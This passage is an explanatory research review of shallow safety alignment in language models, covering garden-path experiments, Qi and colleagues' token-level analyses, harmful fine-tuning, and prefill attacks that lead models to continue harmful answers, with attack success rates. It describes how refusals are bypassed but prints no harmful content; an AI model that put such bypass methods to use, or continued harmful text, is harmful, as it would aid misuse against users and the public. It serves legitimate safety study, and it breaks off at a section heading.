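A misreading can also affect the text that follows. In a 2006 experiment, people completed "While the nurse washed" with an object 33.6% of the time after reading a garden-path sentence, compared with 29.1% after reading a version with a comma. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) adapted this experiment for 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters.

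Each model received a first sentence and then an unrelated second one. Ding compared the probabilities of two strings that contain the same words:

L = log P("While the nurse washed the baby,") − log P("While the nurse washed, the baby")

A high L means that the model favours making the baby the object of "washed". The first sentence came in several versions.

| Version | First sentence |
|---|---|
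| Garden path | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. |
| Comma | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. |
| No possible object | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. |
| No possible object, comma | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. |
| Real object | While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods. |

The garden path's effect on L could come from its missing comma or its particular verb. Ding removed both influences by subtraction and called what was left the residue:

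residue = (L after garden path − L after "slept") − (L after comma − L after "slept" with comma)

The residue averaged 0.72 nats (units of natural-log probability) over the 22 models in this test, which roughly doubles the odds of the object structure. This is 76% of the effect, calculated the same way, of the version in which the deer really is the object. The residue was positive in every model, though in Pythia-160M it was too small to distinguish from zero. On 48 other sets of sentences that Ding had kept back, the median was smaller, at 0.36 nats. When twelve models wrote their own continuations, the residue was an average increase of 5 percentage points in objects.

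To check whether a model had merely picked up a habit of leaving out commas, Ding tested "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", where "they" cannot be the object of "hunted". The comparison showed that about two-thirds of the residue depends on a noun that could have been the object.

The garden path also has an opposite effect, which Ding calls adaptation. The more surprising the disambiguating word in the first sentence, the less the model expected an object in the second. Ding measured this expectation by the surprisal of "cried" in "While the nurse washed the baby cried", which is high if the model expected "the baby" to be the object of "washed". To test whether the surprise was the cause, Ding kept the start of the first sentence fixed and varied only the words after "the deer". More surprising continuations reduced the expectation of an object in the three models where Ding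 had predicted it, and had almost no effect in two where Ding had predicted none.

When models write freely, adaptation to garden-path sentences can hide what remains of the initial misreading. After a garden path, up to 29% of a model's completions were themselves garden-path sentences without a comma. For Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, the share of completions with an object was 17.6 percentage points lower after a garden path than after the comma version. Once Ding excluded the garden-path completions, all 12 models wrote more objects after a garden path than after the comma version.

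### Separating the two effects with activation patching

Activation patching can show where in the first sentence each effect comes from. A researcher runs a model on one text, replaces its hidden states at chosen tokens with states saved from a run on a slightly different text, and lets the computation continue. If the output changes, it depended on something in the replaced states, which a probe alone cannot show.

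Ding first ran the comma version, where "the deer" is clearly a subject, and saved the states of that phrase. Ding then substituted these for the original states in the garden-path sentence at every layer and recomputed the main clause, "ran into the woods". The model then processed the second sentence using the replaced states at "the deer" and the original states everywhere else. A second test combined the original states of "the deer" with the recomputed main clause. For six of the nine models tested, the table gives the share of the residue that remained, so 1 means no change.

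| Model | "The deer" replaced | Main clause replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.28 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.01 | 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.01 | 1.89 |

The residue therefore comes mainly from the states of "the deer", which the model computed before it reached "ran". In the two largest models, almost none of it remained after the replacement, although the margin of error allows for up to about a fifth. Adaptation comes from the main clause. Replacing the main clause nearly doubled the residue in those two models, probably because it removed an effect that had been reducing it.

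When Ding replaced the states with ones from another context in which "the deer" was also an object, 70 to 111% of the residue remained, which suggests that replacing states does not by itself disrupt the model in some general way. A probe distinguished objects from subjects in these states with at least 96% accuracy, but shifting the states along the probe's direction reduced the residue more than random shifts did in only three of seven models.

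Ding also tested plain corrections, such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The model then had to continue "To confirm, the meeting is on". In eight of nine models, the log-odds of the withdrawn day over the correct one were 0.6 to 2.3 nats higher than in a control where Thursday was the day of a dinner. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they were lower. In six models, the withdrawn day influenced the answer through the text after it, including the correction. In the other three, including the two largest, the answer drew directly on the original statement. Ding concludes that adding a correction is a weaker intervention than removing the corrected text.

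Some of Ding's advance predictions failed. Adaptation did not appear in sentences like the one about the guitarist, and an attempt to strengthen the first reading by adding context did not pass its preliminary check. The patching results are more direct evidence, but they cover only nine models.

### How the five predictions fare

All of these experiments concern grammar, reading or everyday facts, and none involves a harmful request. Many of the models had no safety training. The researchers supplied the misleading text, as with a prefill, so the results provide little evidence about how often a model's own output misleads it.

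The best-supported prediction is that an abandoned course leaves traces. If the result carries over to harmful responses, every later token will still have access to the states of the harmful tokens after a model changes course. The change would also leave a trace, which might favour staying on the new course.

The evidence on length is mixed for models, as it is for people. A longer ambiguous stretch does not make the disambiguating word more surprising, but Ding found that it makes models more likely to answer afterwards that the man hunted the deer.

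The evidence partly supports early commitment, because models lean towards one reading before the sentence settles which is correct, but still represent the other. There is little evidence about sentence boundaries. The models that Maina-Kilaas and Levy tested did not show the different pattern that people show at the ends of sentences, but those models were reading and had no opportunity to change course.

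The evidence that models detect a problem separately from producing text is only indirect. Across sentences, Ding found no positive relation between how often models answered "yes" about a misread sentence and how large a residue that sentence left. Misunderstanding a sentence and reusing its structure therefore seem to be different things in a model, but none of these studies tested whether a model can detect an error and keep writing.

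## Why refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens

Many of the models in the garden-path experiments had no safety training, so those results can't show what that training changes. In 2024, Qi and colleagues compared models before and after safety training and introduced the idea of shallow alignment, which is that the training mainly changes the first few tokens. One sign of this is that refusals tend to begin with the same few words. Given 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

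Other researchers had already noticed that chat training in general changes the start of a response most, with the difference fading as the text goes on. Qi and colleagues applied this to safety and argued that it helps explain why several different attacks work on the same models.

### Comparing two models on the same harmful text

A chat model starts out as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. To find out what later training changed, Qi and colleagues needed harmful answers that both versions could read. They got one for each of the 330 instructions from a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safety training no longer worked. They then gave both models an instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of its harmful answer, and compared the models' probabilities for token k:

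KL at position k = KL( chat model's next-token probabilities ‖ base model's next-token probabilities )

In this test, both models predict the next token of a fixed text, so the divergence measures how differently they would continue the same partial response. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found a similar decline in Llama-3.1-8B, from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later.

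Some of this decline probably has nothing to do with safety. The base model has had no chat training, so at the first token it may not even predict an assistant-style reply. After fifty tokens of an answer, it has more context for predicting the rest, and the two models should agree more for that reason alone. The gap between the models also shrinks along the response on harmless requests, though it is smaller there. Bach and colleagues counted the tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the chat model did. On harmless requests the count fell from 30 in the first three positions to 25 after the fifteenth, and on harmful requests it fell from 45 to 35.

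### An untrained model that begins with an apology

A second experiment by Qi and colleagues is easier to interpret because it measures harmful responses directly. They prefilled the base models' responses with the opening words of a refusal and let the models continue. The table gives the percentage of responses that were harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
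| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Without any prefill, the chat versions of these models gave harmful responses 0% and 2.1% of the time. Prefilling a few words of apology therefore made the base models, which had no safety training, about as safe as the chat versions. Qi and colleagues think the base models learned this from ordinary text, where people who write that they cannot do something rarely go on to do it.

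The experiment shows that a developer could get nearly all the safety that ordinary use requires by making a handful of opening phrases more likely. The KL measurements provide evidence that real training does this.

### What a change to one token hides

In Qi and colleagues' extreme case, training blocks the first token of a harmful answer and changes nothing else. A less extreme example, with invented numbers, shows why developers might not notice that the rest is unchanged. Suppose a base model opens with compliance 70% of the time and with a refusal 30% of the time, and a compliant opening leads to a harmful answer 90% of the time. The model then gives harmful answers 63% of the time. Training cuts compliant openings to 0.1% and changes nothing else. The KL divergence is about 1.2 at the first token and 0 at every later one, which is a sharper version of the measured curves. Harmful answers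 fall to 0.09%, so a test with 330 requests would probably find none. But anyone who supplies the compliant opening still gets a harmful answer 90% of the time.

Further training on the later tokens would achieve almost nothing in ordinary use. Even if it made the model switch to a refusal every time it began by complying, the rate of harmful answers could only fall from 0.09% to 0.

### Fine-tuning changes the same tokens

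If most of the effect of safety training is on a few tokens, a little more training should be able to remove it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat (continued training the finished model on new data) using 100 harmful instructions with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

They also examined the process at each token position. The chat model gave the first tokens of the harmful answers very low probabilities, so those tokens had the highest loss (the error that training reduces) and caused the largest adjustments to the model. After a few updates, the model's predictions had changed most at the start of the response.

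Fine-tuning on harmless data had a milder version of the same effect. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on database queries and, separately, on summaries of conversations. After only ten updates, it gave harmful responses 13.6% and 22.1% of the time, respectively. More than 600 updates raised these rates only to 14.9% and 25.5%, so nearly all of the damage came in the first ten. The researchers suggest that the chat model had learned to open its replies with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the new examples went straight to the answer. Correcting the opening tokens took large adjustments, which may have disturbed the refusal openings too.

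To test whether the early tokens were responsible, they built a brake into fine-tuning. It multiplies the usual adjustment at position t by a weight:

weight = 2 × σ( β × (log original probability − log new probability) )

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the fine-tuned model gives the training token a higher probability than the original model did. A larger β makes it shrink faster. If the probability has risen tenfold, the weight is about 0.02 with β = 2, so learning at that position almost stops, and about 0.89 with β = 0.1, so learning continues nearly as before. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

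The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The last column is from a separate run on mathematics problems and shows how well the model could still learn a useful task. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 25.5% of these problems.

| Brake | Harmful responses after harmful fine-tuning (%) | Maths problems solved after maths fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 41.7 |
| Mainly on the first five tokens | 4.6 | 37.4 |
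| β = 0.1 everywhere | 86.2 | 39.4 |
| β = 0.5 everywhere | 7.2 | 34.8 |
| β = 2 everywhere | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Protecting the first five tokens preserved most of the model's refusals, even though the harmful data could still change everything after them. None of these runs protected only the later tokens, so we don't know how much that would have helped. The result also depended on starting the fine-tuning with ten steps at a reduced learning rate. Without those steps, harmful responses rose to 29.1% despite the same protection. The steps didn't help by themselves, since the rate was 89.4% when they were used without the protection.

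The first few tokens may matter partly because of which words they are. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) also protects a small set of tokens during fine-tuning, but selects them by content rather than position. It has Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct respond to harmful questions and finds the tokens whose probabilities differ most from the base model's, summing the differences over all positions.

### A near-certain token teaches very little

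Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, try to explain why training would neglect the later tokens. Their explanation rests on autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to continue whatever course its partial response has taken. Formally, a base model has this property on a set of responses if, for any small number ε, each response has a position t_c after which

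p( next token of the response | request and response so far ) > 1 − ε

The definition is only useful if t_c comes early, since t_c could always be placed at the end of a response. Lyu and colleagues assume that the property holds for both refusals and harmful answers. Under this assumption, once the first few tokens have set the direction of the response, the base model gives each later token a probability close to 1.

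A model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. When it is trained to imitate a sample reply, each step raises the score of the reply's next token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets an increase 99 times as large as one with a probability of 0.99. A base model that would usually comply gives "I cannot" a low probability, so training raises the scores of those words a lot. Once those words are in place, the model already gives the rest of the refusal a high probability, so training changes the later tokens' scores very little.

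This explains why late tokens contribute little to training, but a model uses the same weights at every position. An adjustment made for the sake of the first token could also change its predictions at the two-hundredth. Lyu and colleagues rule this out with a bound on how much the probabilities can respond to changes in the scores:

sum of the squared responses ≤ 1 − p²

At p = 0.99 the bound is about 0.02. When a model is almost certain of the next token, an adjustment barely changes its probabilities, whichever position the adjustment came from.

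Their theorem extends this from one update to many, both for imitation of sample refusals and for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Each update may slightly reduce the base model's certainty at late positions. As long as the total reduction stays small, the next update also has little effect there. By induction, the trained model's late predictions stay within a chosen tolerance of the base model's.

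The theorem needs several assumptions. The model's outputs must change smoothly with its weights, and the size of the gradient (the direction and amount of each adjustment) must have an upper limit. The total amount of training must also satisfy

step size × number of steps × largest gradient ≤ ( √(ε + τ) − √ε ) / α

where τ is the tolerance and α is a constant that depends on how smooth the model is. The left side is the furthest the weights could travel. A short enough journey would leave the predictions close to the base model's at any position, certain or not, so part of the conclusion comes from the assumption. What certainty adds is a longer permitted journey. Lyu and colleagues don't estimate these constants for a real model, so we can't tell whether actual safety training stays within the limit. They also take it as given that training succeeds on the early tokens, and prove only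 that the late ones stay put.

### How certain base models really are

Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each actual next token, using 256 harmful instructions that each had a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of response, the average probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5, but the theorem assumes a value close to 1.

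They regard 0.5 as high for open-ended text, where many words could work equally well, and they describe the result as support for a "soft" version of their assumption. The mathematical result is much weaker in this version. At p = 0.5, the bound on the squared responses is 0.75, compared with 0.02 at p = 0.99, and with a tolerance of 0.05, the permitted path is about a quarter as long.

The push in imitation training is a bigger problem. If p averages 0.5, 1 − p also averages 0.5, even if some tokens are nearly certain and others very uncertain. The average push is then half the largest possible across perhaps two hundred late positions, and together these pushes could easily outweigh those on the first five tokens. They may partly cancel out, since each favours a particular wording, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

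The difficulty comes from confusing certainty about the next word with certainty about the kind of response. A model can be almost certain to continue refusing even when it is hard to predict whether its next word will be "harmful", "illegal" or "dangerous". The refusal-opening experiment is good evidence that base models tend to continue the kind of response they have begun, even when the exact wording is uncertain. An explanation of shallow alignment should probably start from that tendency.

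### Training pressure where harm is still undecided

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a theory of this kind but no experiments to test it. The theory covers reinforcement learning in which the model writes its own responses and training lowers their average harm while penalising divergence from the base model. Young proves that the gradient at each position depends on how much the choice of token there changes the expected harm, H(t). If every likely next token leads to the same H, the gradient is zero, even if the wording is still uncertain.

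The invented example from the start of this reference shows the difference in scale. The model opened with a refusal 90% of the time, after which H was 0.01, and with compliance 10% of the time, after which H was 0.60. With two options, the pressure on the choice is the product of their probabilities and the difference in harm, here 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.59, or about 0.053. By the twelfth token of the compliant answer, H had reached 0.97. If two equally likely words would now take it to 0.96 or 0.98, the pressure is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.005. The model gets to this point in at most a tenth of its responses, so this choice contributes at most 0.0005 to the average, about a hundredth of what the first token contributes.

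Young defines the "harm horizon" as the point after which the tokens so far fully determine the harm, and proves that the harm term contributes no gradient at any position beyond it. In a simplified model with separate parameters for each position, the KL divergence at a position after light training is also smaller when the expected squared change in H there is smaller. Real models share parameters across positions, so their late predictions can still drift from the base model's. Beyond the horizon this drift is unrelated to harm, so a high KL divergence late in a response does not prove deeper safety.

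This theory handles a next-token probability of 0.5 better than Lyu and colleagues' theory does. However, it assumes an early decision and derives an early change in the model from that assumption. Finding the early change is therefore only weak evidence of an early decision, because other explanations also predict it.

### Incomplete learning

Some months before Young and Lyu, Bach and colleagues published an explanation based on incomplete learning. In their account, safety training starts to change the model's preferences all along the response but becomes too weak to finish. One reason they give is that later tokens depend on a longer context, which they think dilutes the training signal as it passes through the network. The other is that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parts of the model that handle them receive corrections from many positions at once.

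They give a formula for the size of the gradient at each position, but they measure the KL divergence and the number of tokens the base model favours, neither of which measures the training signal. The same objective also trains models on ordinary documents, and those models learn to predict late tokens well. That would be hard to explain if long contexts generally diluted the signal.

The count of favoured tokens is also an awkward measure of unfinished learning, because even a perfectly trained model would have tokens that its base model favoured. Probabilities add up to 1, so training cannot make some tokens more likely without making others less likely. The most frequent favoured tokens in Bach and colleagues' data were punctuation, formatting and common words, which they take as a sign that training only partly changes general habits of style. This pattern might equally mean that much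 of the difference between the two models has little to do with safety.

They did find that penalising the favoured tokens at every step of generation cut the success of short prefill attacks from 47.5% to 0.2%. Intervening at late positions is therefore useful, but this result doesn't explain why the original training left those positions as they were.

### Examples that training data lack

Qi and colleagues explain this more simply, without a theory of gradients, by pointing out that training data almost never contain a refusal that follows a harmful start.

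People who write sample replies don't start answering a harmful request and then refuse mid-sentence. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and could in principle start to comply. But once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely does so, and is therefore rarely penalised for what it would write after such a start. Young's theory includes this effect, since a position that the model rarely reaches contributes little to the average.

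DPO is harder to explain this way because its rejected responses can be complete harmful answers, so training also covers the later harmful tokens in context. It makes those tokens less likely but gives no example of refusing partway through a harmful answer. DPO's updates also shrink as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses grows, and making the first harmful token very unlikely can produce much of that gap. This may be why training on whole harmful answers could still mainly change the first few tokens, although none of these papers isolates the effect.

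If the training data is the reason, then training on different data should change the later tokens too. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on refusals that followed harmful openings, its KL divergence from the base model rose over the later tokens of harmful answers. This result makes the data explanation the best supported of the four. It is also compatible with the others, since missing examples and weak gradients could both contribute.

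### Training that reaches further

Newer methods also show that shallowness depends on how developers train a model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how far training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response. At positions 20 to 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with the ordinary method and 9.0 with a staged one. Even the ordinary method changed these later tokens considerably. If the logarithms are natural, a reduction of 3.3 leaves a typical unsafe token with about a twenty-seventh of its former probability.

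Reasoning models also have more room for such changes, in the reasoning they write out. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains them to reason about safety and reports a KL divergence that stays high throughout the response on safety data but very low on general questions. *ShallowDefend* (2026) deliberately keeps the change near the start. The model first writes an assessment and an explicit decision, and the divergence is concentrated there instead of in an apology. Overwriting the decision made the following reply safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change.

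*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still calls deep alignment an open challenge. It also lists findings that safety training is shallow in other ways, for example that refusal depends on a small share of a model's neurons or on a single direction in its hidden states. These findings concern where refusal sits inside the network, and a model could be shallow in that sense without its safety training being concentrated in the first few tokens of a response. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is more cautious about shallow alignment, finding the evidence compatible with it in selected models and settings but not sufficient to conclude that post-training affects only style.

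### A changed token is not yet a decision

KL divergence compares two models, but when a response becomes harmful depends on a single model and the continuations it could write. A base model has had no safety training, yet its H(t) also changes as it writes, and a short apology can bring H(t) close to 0.

Differences in wording alone can produce a large divergence, and training can change the outcome a lot while producing only a small one. In an invented example, the base model has a 0.001% chance of breaking off to refuse at every token of a harmful answer, and training raises this to 1%. The KL divergence at each position is only about 0.06, which would hardly show on a graph that starts at 1.8. Over 100 tokens, though, the chance of breaking off at some point rises from 0.1% to 63%.

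Young notes that a zero gradient shows where training did not push the model to change, and the base model may already be safe or harmful at that position for other reasons. Young therefore proposes measuring, at each depth of a harmful partial response, both the divergence from the base model and the probability that the model starts to refuse.

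## What harmful text already in the response does to the rest of it

Researchers can directly measure how often a model stops producing harmful text once its response has become harmful. They take a complete harmful answer to a request, use its first k tokens as a prefill, and let the model write the rest. Repeating this for many requests and several values of k gives a curve, where each point estimates the average of H(k) over the requests.

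The curve can climb steadily without breaking the martingale rule, because that rule only covers tokens drawn from the model's own probabilities. In a prefill, someone else chose every token because it belongs to a harmful answer.

### Harmful outcomes by length of prefill

In 2024, Qi and colleagues published such a curve for Llama-2-7B-Chat. They took the prefills from the same harmful GPT-3.5 Turbo answers they had used to compare base and chat models, and used GPT-4 to judge the results.

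| Harmful tokens supplied | Harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 42.1 |
| 10 | 51.5 |
| 20 | 56.1 |
| 40 | 57.0 |

The first five tokens, only a few words, account for about three-quarters of the total rise, and the next 35 add 15 percentage points. This fits the prediction that most of the rise comes early, before any harmful detail appears. Still, 43% of the responses did not end in harm even after 40 tokens, so on many requests the model was not committed to a harmful answer.

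The average of 57% could mean that the outcome was open on every request or already fixed on most of them. If all 330 requests had the same 57% chance, luck alone would make the rate vary by about 2.7 points between runs. At 40 tokens it varied by only 0.4 points, which suggests that many requests had a nearly fixed outcome. But this is weak evidence, because there were only three runs and the variation at 20 tokens was 2.5 points.

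Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested newer models and much longer prefills. Their harmful text came from a GPT model they had deliberately misaligned, which answered every request in four standard test sets with answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They cut these answers off after tens to thousands of tokens, let each tested model continue, and searched the next 50 tokens for a refusal.

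On AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, prefilling the response with 25 tokens of harmful text cut the refusal rate from about 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which Zhang and colleagues consider more deeply aligned, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 prefilled tokens. After 500, Google's Gemma-2-9b-it refused 0% to 1.3% of the time, depending on the test set.

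Twenty-five tokens are less than 1% of an average answer in this experiment, and 500 tokens are about a seventh. A refusal at either point would still have withheld most of the answer, so the models did not continue merely because there was nothing left to withhold.

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found the weakness in all the major current open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Some reasoning models partly resisted generic prefills.

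The results also support the prediction that recovery gets harder as the prefill gets longer, and they do so more consistently than the experiments on human readers did. The reason is unclear, because a longer prefill contains more harmful content and is also stronger evidence that the text is a compliant answer. None of these experiments included the test with harmless filler, which could show whether commitment increases with length alone.

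### A harmful span in the middle of a refusal

In most prefill experiments, the harmful text comes first, so the effects of its position and its content are hard to separate. Lyu and colleagues separated them in 2026 by having the model continue partial responses that began as a refusal and, after a random number of tokens, switched to a short span from a harmful answer.

Once a response contained harmful text, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it each failed to return to a refusal more than 75% of the time. The failure rate generally rose with the length of the harmful text, but even ten tokens had a large effect.

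Lyu and colleagues also compared harmful spans inside a refusal with harmful spans at the start of the response. For this test they used a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had fine-tuned on ordinary refusals and harmless examples. The table gives the percentage of continuations without a refusal.

| Length of harmful span (tokens) | At the start of the response | Inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
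| 25 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| 50 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| 75 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| 100 | 84.3 | 85.8 |

The two columns differ by at most two points, which is within the usual variation between runs. By this measure, the model was no better protected when it had already begun to refuse.

This is a problem for the view that the first few tokens settle everything. An opening refusal seems to matter mainly because of what it leads the model to write next, and it has little influence left once someone replaces that text. If it directly affected everything after it, it should have helped the model resist a harmful span later on. In ordinary use, where nobody replaces the text, a response that opens with a refusal is about as safe as a response can be. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the opening words of a refusal, neither model gave any harmful responses.

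A refusal can be settled after a few tokens if the model is left to sample on its own, and still be easy to overturn much later by inserting text. Suppose H has fallen to 0.01 once a refusal is under way. By the martingale rule, the chance that the model's own sampling ever raises H to 0.75 is at most 0.01/0.75, or about 1.3%. The inserted span moves the model to a partial response it would almost never have reached by itself, so the result does not show that the outcome of an ordinary refusal stays open.

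The way Lyu and colleagues counted successes may also exaggerate the effect. They counted an attack as successful if none of a list of refusal phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens. But a model that has already written that it cannot help may be less likely to repeat it. It might drop the harmful topic and offer safe advice without using any phrase on the list, which would count as a success for the attack. The test could therefore miss some of the protection the earlier refusal provides. Judging the whole continuation would give a more reliable comparison.

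Even so, the result is surprising given the garden-path experiments. Ding found that an abandoned reading continues to affect a model's later text, so an abandoned refusal might also be expected to make the model more likely to refuse again. Any such effect was too weak to show up here, but it might appear in a finer measure, such as the probability of a refusal at each later token.

### Separate parts of the model for continuing and refusing

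If a few words can overturn a refusal, the model presumably has a tendency to continue harmful text even while it refuses. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for this tendency in the attention heads of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each layer of a model has many attention heads, which are small units that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one.

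Researchers compared prompts that the model refuses with versions of the same prompts that get it to continue instead, as a prefill does. They swapped the activity of one attention head at a time between the two cases to find the few that mattered most, then silenced each of those in turn. They called the head a safety head if silencing it made harmful responses more common, and a continuation head if it made them less common.

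Strengthening the heads had the opposite effect to silencing them. On AdvBench, Llama's attack success rate was 16% without any intervention. It fell to about 4% when the researchers strengthened three safety heads and rose to 64% when they strengthened three continuation heads. On a second test set, the rate was 58% without intervention, 16% with the safety heads strengthened, and 92% with the continuation heads strengthened.

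The model always took its most probable token in these tests, so each request had one fixed outcome, and the rates count how many requests switched from one outcome to the other. Changing only three heads switched many requests, which suggests that the two tendencies were fairly evenly matched on a large share of requests. Hanna and Mueller similarly found that both readings of garden-path sentences were active at once.

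The experiment did not establish that the heads' roles are as specific as the names "safety" and "continuation" suggest. Deng and colleagues sorted the heads by their effect on harmful responses, so a "continuation head" might have several unrelated functions. Strengthening a head well beyond its normal range can also disturb a model in ways that never happen in ordinary use. The responses were at most 32 tokens long, so the experiment does not show whether the same heads still compete after hundreds of tokens of harmful text. The safety heads might be inactive by then, which would help explain the long-prefill results, or they might still be active but outweighed, in which case a small intervention might restore the refusal.

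### How much forced text can tell us

The main objection to all these experiments is that the model would rarely have written the prefill itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that strong models rarely produce long harmful answers, so they had to get theirs from a misaligned model. Lyu and colleagues' partial responses are even more unusual, because few texts refuse a request and then start to fulfil it in the next few words.

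Prefill tests insert text that the model may rarely write itself, which seriously limits what they show about when a response is settled in ordinary use. A model that almost never starts by complying with harmful requests could do terribly on every prefill test and still be very safe for someone who only types requests. Prefill curves are much better evidence about how late an outcome can be changed, because the unnatural text is then the intervention being studied.

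Models sometimes produce harmful openings without a prefill, however. Qi and colleagues repeated an earlier attack that only changes the sampling settings and draws many responses, so the model writes the whole response, including the opening. The attack succeeded on 54.9% of their usual requests and 84.3% of another set. Other attacks alter the request to make a compliant opening more likely, and one of these succeeded on 36.5% of the usual requests.

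It is harder to say whether a model treats another model's text like its own. Unfamiliar wording might make recovery less likely, because safety training contains almost no examples of turning back from such text. It might also make recovery more likely, if an abrupt change of style weakens the model's tendency to continue. This could be tested by collecting the rare harmful openings that a model writes itself, letting it continue from them many times, and comparing the results with those for another model's text of the same length.

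The measured rate of harmful responses also depends on the judge. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 judged 57.0% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses harmful after 40 tokens of harmful text. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, which used the list of refusal phrases instead, the figure was 80.4% after 50 tokens, even though their copy of the model had received extra training in refusing. Both experiments used the same 330 requests. The ten extra tokens are unlikely to explain the gap, because Qi and colleagues' curve was almost flat by 40 tokens. The phrase list probably explains some of it, because it counts evasive, confused or harmless continuations as successes, along with refusals that come after the 50th token.

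Zhang and colleagues also searched for refusal phrases, so a refusal rate below 10% does not mean that more than 90% of the responses were harmful, though some were. In their examples, Claude continued 100 to 200 tokens of generic harmful text, sometimes with more than 4,000 tokens of harmful material that contained nearly all of the harmful detail.

Most of the detailed curves also come from small or old models. Llama-2-7B-Chat dates from 2023 and has 7 billion parameters, and Anthropic no longer lists Claude Sonnet 4 as a current model. The 2026 survey of open-weight models is better evidence that the weakness persists, but it doesn't show whether the strongest closed models stop refusing at the same depths.

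### Newer models and the end of prefilling on Claude

Anthropic tests new models for susceptibility to prefills. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, lists this alongside measures such as compliance with harmful system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model). Anthropic states in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the test report released with the model, that it resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but is slightly more susceptible to prefills.

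The change was minor, so it is only weak evidence, but we might expect it if refusing a request and turning back from a harmful start are partly separate abilities, since training could then improve one without the other. Audit scores of this kind summarise behaviour across many test conversations, so they can't be converted into a refusal rate after 25 or 100 tokens and don't show whether newer models have a flatter curve than Claude Sonnet 4 did.

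The newest Claude models reject prefills, so outsiders can no longer measure that curve on them in the usual way. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once called prefilling a "powerful technique" for skipping introductions, setting the format of a reply or keeping a character consistent in role-play.

Anthropic's stated reason for ending prefilling is that newer models follow instructions well enough that most uses no longer need it. The only refusals its guide mentions are unnecessary ones, which developers used to get around with a prefill and which Anthropic says are now less of a problem. Anthropic does not present the change as a safety measure, though it blocks the simplest form of the attack.

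The restriction limits what users can submit and need not change the model. If the model arrived at the same harmful partial response another way, it might be just as likely to continue it as before. Developers of open-weight models can't use this protection, because their users control the software that assembles the input.

Developers who want a newer Claude model to finish an interrupted reply now have to quote the unfinished text in a user message. This puts the text before the assistant header, so the model begins a new response at position 0, where safety training usually has its strongest effect.

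Developers can still insert assistant messages earlier in a conversation, so a newer Claude model may read a reply it never wrote. Anthropic has separate rules for a model's reasoning. Under what it calls preserved thinking, it expects developers to keep reasoning from earlier turns consistent. This applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

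## Sentence boundaries as places where a model can change course

Prefill experiments show how often a model returns to refusing after harmful text, but they rarely show at which word it does so. People correct themselves most often at the ends of phrases, so one of the five predictions was that a model's returns to safety would cluster just after such boundaries. The most detailed evidence comes from a single response by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how the model began to answer a request about making a bomb and refused one sentence later.

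### Tracing what produces a word

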